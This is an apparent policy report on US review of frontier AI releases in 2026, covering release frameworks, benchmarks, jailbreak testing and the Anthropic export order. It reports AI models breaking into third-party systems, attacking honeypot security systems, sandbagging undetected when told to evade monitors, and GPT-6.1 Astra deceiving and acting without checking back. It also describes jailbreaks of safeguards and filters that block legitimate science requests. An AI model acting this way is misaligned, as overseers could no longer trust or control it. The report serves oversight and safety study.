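Under ECCN 4E091, the former export entry for model weights, developers could check their training computation against a published threshold, but that number was a poor indicator of capability. A capability test measures what officials care about, but a developer can take it only once there is a model to test. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy recommends combining the approaches, with a public screen so that developers know whether to expect a review, and detailed tests that remain classified. De Mooy notes that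 the government has long published performance thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its own assessment methods secret.

Publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, but not the test questions, seems like a good compromise. It would give little help to attackers or to developers who want to train their models to score just below the threshold, and publishing the questions would help both.

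### The framework that nobody has published

A White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia the next day. The order classifies the benchmarks and lets officials decide who learns the threshold, but it doesn't classify the framework. The official told Axios that the White House didn't have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

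What outsiders know comes mostly from anonymous sources. The most detailed account is from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*:

- The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had clearly defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
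- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, and officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

The restriction on employees could matter a great deal because AI companies often use a new model internally for months before customers see it, and most proposals for regulating releases ignore that period. If the reports are right, the framework would cover some of this internal use, but only during the 30 days and only for companies that choose to take part.

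Testing a model when it is ready to launch gives more accurate results, because later training can change what a model does, but it leaves little time to act on them. A biologist whose proposal fails review can redesign the experiment before starting it, whereas a developer at this stage has already paid for training and probably planned the launch, so any serious change is expensive.

Accounts of the framework conflict on several points. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they hadn't seen the details before the meeting. Both could be true if officials changed the draft or showed the companies only part of it.

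It is also unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models. Nolan's sources thought it left them out, while Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports only that they came up at the meeting. Leaving them out would spare their developers some work, but Nolan reports that some of these developers worry customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Excluding open-weight models would also leave the leading Chinese ones outside the review, although a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA anyway.

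The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed other things outsiders couldn't determine, including whether it stops American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a review before the framework existed. It had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June 2026. After it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that the government knew who these partners were. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI was working to make the models generally available as fast as it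 could.

On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations were approved and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the federal government vetted the first recipients.

The review followed the order only loosely. Under the order, the government examines a model before the trusted partners receive it, but the partners were already using the GPT-5.6 models while officials decided about the public launch. De Mooy argues that the episode showed how little the order settles. The order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out.

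OpenAI could legally have refused to delay the launch. Its reasons for agreeing aren't public, but it would have known that two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The delay was also short, and a company that wants good relations with the government might have accepted it without any threat. The case shows that an official request can postpone a major launch, but not how a developer would respond to a request to wait six months.

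No one has published what the officials tested or found. If they found that GPT-5.6 could help attackers, the twelve days may have given about 100 organisations time to fix their systems, but if they found nothing of concern, OpenAI and its customers waited almost two weeks for little benefit. De Mooy wants the government to announce a written decision with reasons at the end of each review, and to let the developer release the model if officials miss their deadline. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if short-staffed testers missed the deadline.

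### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was examining models before the order. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

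These agreements seem to cover a wider range of dangers than the order does. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, a trade site's summary, describes testing models without their usual protections to find out what they could contribute to cyberattacks, weapons development or disinformation. Testers can also work in classified settings. Microsoft agreed to help look for unexpected behaviour, which adds some questions about reliability to those about misuse.

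Removing a model's safeguards is important for judging its dual-use capability. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell. Safeguard testing separately examines whether the refusals hold up against a determined user.

CAISI's current role is less clear. The order doesn't name it, and gives NIST's director only a consulting role in setting up the new process. De Mooy reports that, days after the president signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never guaranteed public results. Those agreements also didn't include every leading developer. But a civilian body that sometimes published its findings gave outsiders some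 way to check a company's claims.

### What each review measures and whom it binds

| | Biology policy | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | Proposed research with a biological agent | An AI model before release to trusted partners | AI models before and after release |
| What they measure | The chance of seven dangerous outcomes, weighed against the benefits | Advanced cyber capabilities; the framework reportedly adds undefined national security risks | Reportedly cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation and unexpected behaviour |
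| Who starts the review | The researcher, in writing | The developer, voluntarily | The developer, under an agreement |
| Main omissions | Most purely computational work; research at institutions with no federal funding | Non-cyber harms, at least in the order's text; apparently open-weight models | Developers without an agreement |
| Time limit | 90 days where practicable | Up to 30 days of government access | None made public |
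| Effect of a refusal | No federal funding | No legal effect under the order | No known power to block a release |

Biology committees and the NSA director also treat benefits differently. Biologists have to explain the benefits of their research, and a committee weighs these against the danger. The NSA director considers only capability, so a model that is excellent at repairing software could be covered because of the same skill that makes it useful. Considering only capability does no harm if coverage just leads to testing and early access for defenders. It would be a poor basis for refusing a release, because it leaves out what the public would lose.

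Because the order focuses on cyber capabilities, a model could give expert help with a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. Officials might include it under the framework's reported wording on national security risks, but only if the developer submitted it and the officials read that wording broadly. The biology policy wouldn't cover the model's training, because that is computational work.

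A refusal under the biology policy blocks federal funding, and so constrains most university scientists. A virologist whose proposal is refused could look for a private sponsor, but the university would then have to report the research each year to its main federal funder of life sciences. The policy also strongly encourages the university to stop any such research that is dangerous. An institution that takes no federal money is only warned that ignoring the rules may affect its chances of getting federal funding later.

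Under the AI order, officials cannot refuse a release. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define coverage too narrowly, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the risks. The Next Web also notes that a company in a hurry to launch can opt out. To stop a developer who won't cooperate, the government has to use a different legal power, as it did with Anthropic in June.

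The university model that finds exploitable flaws in source code might not reach any of these reviewers. The project isn't biological research, the team plans to post the weights openly, and the university has no agreement with CAISI. If the model were capable enough, the team could ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model, although companies that work with open weights aren't sure officials would accept a submission. Otherwise the team itself would have to test the model and decide whether to publish.

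## How reviews handle unreliable models and deliberate misuse

A model can be unreliable and harm a user who means well, or a user can deliberately use it to harm other people. American officials mostly measure what a model can do, so developers do most of the testing for unreliability and misuse.

### Two users with different needs

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of task right on one attempt in four. A pharmacist can't use it for dosages, because every answer has to be right. An intruder who wants a working attack probably can use it, because one success is enough and the intruder can keep running the model and can usually tell when an attack has worked. Intruders whose failed attempts set off alarms need some reliability, but much less than the pharmacist does.

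Testers measure reliability by giving the model ordinary tasks and counting the failures. To measure resistance to misuse, they search for any request, however strange, that gets the model to help with a harmful task. An attacker can use a simple script to make 1,000 attempts, so even a safeguard that stops 999 in 1,000 can fail.

The remedies differ because the pharmacist will read a warning, check an answer or install a corrected version, while the intruder will ignore the warning and keep the old version if it is more useful. Safeguards against misuse therefore have to work without the user's cooperation.

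Some models also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, treats this danger as separate from malicious users. Such actions are closer to unreliability than to misuse, since the user may have wanted something harmless, but the damage can look like a cyberattack. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into a third party's real systems.

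### Repeated trials and variants of a question

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, models must say how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The Google researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran them repeatedly. This shows when a model answers a question correctly once but gets it wrong the next time, or solves one version but fails on another that is almost the same.

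The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models dropped much further, to as low as 18.6% among a dozen representative models, although all of them could solve nearly all the question families at least some of the time.

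Errors don't seem to be random. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen answers (four variants with four attempts each) right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their errors probably cluster in particular questions. This helps reviewers, who can warn users about a known weak spot more easily than about mistakes that could turn up anywhere.

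Kelly and colleagues found one such weakness in vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A developer with these results might release a model for general use but advise customers to have a person check anything it reads from an image.

The scores don't measure how often an ordinary user would see a mistake. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam overrepresents questions that models get wrong. It also leaves out long tasks, where small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, would finish a 50-step job correctly only about 36% of the time.

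*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, avoids part of the selection problem. The paper argues that when testers check that people can solve a question, they should ignore how models do on it. It also reports that models are consistently weak on easy visual tasks. It presents the benchmark as a test of a prerequisite for reliable visual assistance, and doesn't treat a good score as proof that a whole system is reliable. A reviewer could reasonably hold back a navigation aid for blind people because of a poor score, but would need trials of the finished product before approving it.

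### Behaviour under pressure

Easy questions don't reveal what a model does when it can't finish its task by legitimate means. OpenAI built two tests for this.

One test puts the model in an office setting, just after an automatic reviewer has rejected something it tried to do. The model can stop, look for a safer way, retry a similar command, or exploit a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures, and reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

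The other test uses "honeypots", tempting targets planted by testers. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking test in the Hugging Face incident and checked whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks without cheating. OpenAI ran both models in a simulation without their usual protections, so 56% isn't the rate customers would have seen.

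A perfect score on tests like these is good evidence, but a model that passes 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of around 3%. It might also behave better in a test than in real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but a reviewer still has to trust good results somewhat less when a model is better at evading monitors.

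OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to everyday work than a honeypot, but the count still depends on the monitors detecting the misbehaviour.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

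The model's main attraction, its ability to handle tasks without human help, may have contributed to the problem. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement in this ability. Beaumont (2026) writes in the Associated Press account, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when blocked will finish more jobs, but it may do so by getting around a block that its user wanted to keep.

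None of these reasons involves a hostile user. The requests could have been ordinary, so better filters for malicious ones wouldn't have helped. OpenAI could perhaps have released the model with tighter limits, such as having it ask the user to approve every action, but the model would then have lost much of the independence that made it attractive to customers.

The news reports differ on whether the decision was final. Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, while Beaumont described a delay. Either way, OpenAI stopped a launch because of how the model behaved when nobody was trying to misuse it.

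Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best followed its restrictions. Developers therefore can't assume that a good result for one version will hold for the next, even if their names are nearly the same.

Shelving a model also doesn't protect the company that built it, because staff may already be using it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides safety work by stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff use them, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. When outsiders get access, it adds protection against misuse.

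### What the Energy Department requires for its own AI

Someone who buys or installs a model can also limit its uses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) sets such limits on the department's own use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, which White House guidance defines roughly as those where a model's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

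The process works as follows:

1. A working group has written a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. Offices fill it in when they plan a project, and the chief information officer's staff ask for it when they review AI purchases.
2. Offices also report their high-impact uses in a yearly inventory.
3. The person responsible for a high-impact use has to put minimum risk practices in place. The White House guidance includes testing before use and continued monitoring among these.
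4. If that person can't do so, the department's Chief AI Officer decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use.

This makes sense because the same model can be safe in one job and unsafe in another. An assistant that sometimes invents a reference may be fine for a first draft of a memo but not for a reactor safety analysis. The department's guide to generative AI also recommends keeping a person involved throughout. But the process relies heavily on self-reporting, so an office that misjudges its own project could escape the stricter rules until someone else notices.

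The compliance plan covers AI that the department uses, so it doesn't fill the gap that the Risk Matrix leaves. A laboratory that posts a model for others to download doesn't have to put it through these steps unless the department uses the model too. The laboratories must announce their software on the public platform DOE CODE, but an announcement doesn't measure how well a released model works.

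The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory where staff check models for vulnerabilities, resistance to attack and suitability for critical energy systems. It also describes AI tools for assessing the nuclear risks of outside companies' models. A department laboratory with a risky release would therefore have colleagues who know how to examine it.

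### Working out who might misuse a model

A misuse review begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what they want and how the AI model could help. Zhang describes the attacker using six attributes, such as skill, money and time. The reviewer also has to identify the step that the AI model would make easier, since a criminal who already has a working attack gains little from a model that can write one.

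NIST's voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which reached its second draft in January 2025, advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and manage it before release. NIST's broader profile for generative AI covers both unreliability and misuse, including "confabulation", where a model confidently gives false information, and easier access to information about weapons. The Energy Department plans to draw on that profile for its own AI.

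Anthropic designed the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, around three threats it expected: attackers who could make money from cyberattacks, well-funded groups wanting help with dangerous biology, and competitors trying to copy the model by training on its answers (distillation). It built classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests, to cover all three.

Anthropic previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It then tested whether its newest models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. Because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, Fable 5 now passes most biology and chemistry requests to a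 weaker model. Many of those requests come from scientists with good reasons, and Anthropic says it hopes to narrow the restriction.

Reviewers can also write threat models for unreliable systems, treating the model itself as the attacker. In its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered how the model might use powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research.

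### Testing the safeguards

Once reviewers have identified the people they are worried about, they can test whether a model's safeguards would stop them. A jailbreak is a technique that gets around those safeguards. It can be narrow, unlocking a single behaviour, or universal, unlocking a class of harmful behaviours.

Developers usually build several layers of safeguards against misuse, starting with the model's own trained refusals. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and other layers may catch what the model misses, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for patterns of abuse afterwards.

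Anthropic tested Fable 5's classifiers against increasingly determined attackers. The classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks when there was no attempt to evade them. An outside partner then tried single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In a harder test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short task and could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it.

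In a programme that paid for discoveries, human testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. That result deserves at least as much weight as the 1,000 hours, because real attackers would have months. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

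Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so a small jailbreak may unlock only those requests. The drawback is that ordinary users can have harmless requests blocked. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and that users got an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. It tells users when this happens. Without that notice, they might trust the weaker model's answer too much.

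A few days after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and the government responded with an export order. Developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious such a failure was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available
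- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique

A trick that anyone can copy from a public forum would score high on discoverability. If it only gets the model to do what free models already do, it would score low on capability gain, and the developer could reasonably fix it without taking the model offline.

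Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale should help, but a developer that scores its own failures has a reason to score them low. The capability score also depends on what else is available, so it can fall even if the developer fixes nothing. CAISI or another outside tester could check the scores, and Anthropic has offered government testers early access to its models and their safeguards.

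### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

A developer that doesn't yet trust its safeguards can first release a model to a small group of users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities. The partners joined a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

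The public had to wait nine weeks for a Mythos-level model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had originally considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 was more capable than any model the company had previously released for general use, so Anthropic was relying on better safeguards rather than a weaker model.

Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5 that day. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted for Glasswing partners. A planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. A hospital's security team could then get help with hacking tests without getting help with biological viruses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* continues the split between the two versions.

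OpenAI did something similar in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got Astra first and that paying customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It chose these stages itself, whereas Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reports that in June officials had asked to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

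Staged access has some weaknesses. Each new partner brings more employees whose accounts an attacker could steal. Early warning is useful only if software makers fix the flaws and their customers install the fixes, which often takes longer than nine weeks. Organisations outside the chosen group get no head start of their own, and a small water utility may need one more than a large bank.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and the November pause

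Some attackers split a harmful project into many requests that look innocent on their own. To catch them, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It has promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. Companies with confidential material may still dislike the policy, but without records Anthropic could miss an attack spread over several weeks.

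OpenAI's monitors also check the model's reasoning and behaviour for unauthorised actions of its own, and can stop a task partway through. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then be able to review the action, while a task running through the programming interface stops without that option. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

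If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user on 12 June because of the export order. By the time Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier for the technique Amazon had reported, which it blocked in over 99% of cases. Customers didn't have to install anything, and nobody could keep using the old version.

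In November, Anthropic went further and announced that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them.

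Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Amodei's new essay as a sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown.

The wait before training and the pause on general release address different problems. A longer wait wouldn't stop criminals from misusing a finished model, and better filters would do little about a model that deceives the people training it. The pause still allows a restricted launch like Mythos Preview's. Outsiders will find it easier to judge the pause if Anthropic says how good the filters must be before it ends.

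### When the weights are public

Most of these remedies work because the developer controls the computers that run the model. The developer loses that control once anyone can download the weights.

| Remedy | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can try to get around them but can't remove them | Users can remove them with further training |
| Separate classifiers | The developer runs them on every request | Users can run the model without them |
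| Monitoring | The developer can spot patterns of abuse | The developer can't see private use |
| Staged access | The developer decides who joins and when | Everyone has access, so there are no stages left |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Warnings and corrected versions | The developer can update the model for everyone | Careful users can adopt them and hostile users can ignore them |

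Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ mainly in the safeguards Anthropic places around it. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, it would in effect publish Mythos 5 as well. It could also publish the safeguard classifiers, but an attacker would run the model without them.

Remedies for unreliability remain much more effective after publication than safeguards against misuse. A hospital that downloads a model wants it to work, so it has reason to repeat the developer's tests, run its own monitors and install better versions. Publication may even improve reliability, since outside researchers can examine the weights and find faults the developer missed. A reviewer worried only about mistakes therefore has much less reason to oppose open release than one worried about misuse.

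A reviewer considering open release should test the model after removing its refusals and training it further on the dangerous task, because an attacker will probably try both. Measuring how often the original version refuses is of little use. The reviewer should then compare the modified model with what people can already download, much as Anthropic's capability criterion does for jailbreaks.

If the result is worrying, the developer still has several choices before it posts the weights. It can publish a smaller model, retrain the model without the most dangerous material, keep the model on its own servers, or use staged access first and publish later. The university team with the flaw-finding model could let software maintainers use it on a university server for three months, help them fix what it finds, and then post the weights. Attackers would eventually get the same model, but there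 would be fewer unfixed flaws for them to find.

After publication, the team can still ask hosting sites to remove the model and publish a list of its known errors for the people who rely on it. The team can also tell maintainers which kinds of flaw the model finds most easily, so they can check for those first. The reviewer can still refuse to release the training data, the tools that make the model easier to use, or a more capable second version.

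## The June 2026 export licence order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government effectively forced Anthropic to switch off two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

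### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that officials hadn't objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5. The executive order was voluntary, so the company didn't legally need the government's approval or non-objection.

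Amazon's researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on Thursday 11 June during a scheduled call with the White House about something else. Officials asked Jassy to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

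Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., nobody could use either model.

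News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He gave no reason and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff. Export law doesn't count US permanent residents as foreign persons, although most news reports described the requirement as covering all foreign nationals.

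Anthropic cut off Americans, though Lutnick had not told it to, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were at an impasse a day later, but they resumed, and Lutnick then lifted the requirement in two steps.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
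|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every foreign person and destination | Licence required for every foreign person and destination |
| 26 June | No change | No licence required for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign employees |
| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

The second letter listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The third letter, quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), ended the requirement for both models.

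In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. These terms come from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

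Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about giving access to more partners, including foreign ones. Since the licence requirement had ended, this coordination must have had a basis other than the letter.

Secondary accounts differ on the dates. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts the second letter one week after the first, but the gap was two weeks. Sobhan writes that the restrictions lasted about three weeks. By the dates on the letters, the licence requirement for Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

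### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks claimed the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

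Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports the government's view that Anthropic dismissed its concerns. It also cites a source close to Anthropic who denied this, saying the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on.

The two sides also disagree about what the jailbreak unlocked. Fox Business reports that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic maintains that it exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models. The company tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration.

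If those tests are right, the specific findings gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed with the company and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, so they don't rule out that someone could have taken the technique further. Officials had a day to decide and may have worried about that.

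Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, describe a dispute over who could use the earlier Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to fears that China would get or copy the model.

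This background helps explain the choice of export law, since a licence requirement is a natural response to a suspicious foreign customer. A requirement that named only that customer would have been enough.

### What CAISI's tests found

Anthropic says that in the few cases where its new classifier doesn't block Amazon's technique, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than the old one.

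Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after this change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is weak evidence on its own, because it is the company's summary of tests on its own product and doesn't include a success rate or describe the attacks.

If the summary is accurate, though, it is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the first letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, faced questions about the evidence at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. Kessler didn't describe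 any CAISI finding that supported the order.

CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong in general and still considered this particular gap serious. Without the results, outsiders can't tell.

### Why BIS could act in an afternoon

An is-informed letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments, and the letter can stay confidential. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

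The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that BIS can send is-informed letters without their formal approval and that this letter had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June, because neither Anthropic nor its customers could learn any of this from the letter imposing the requirement.

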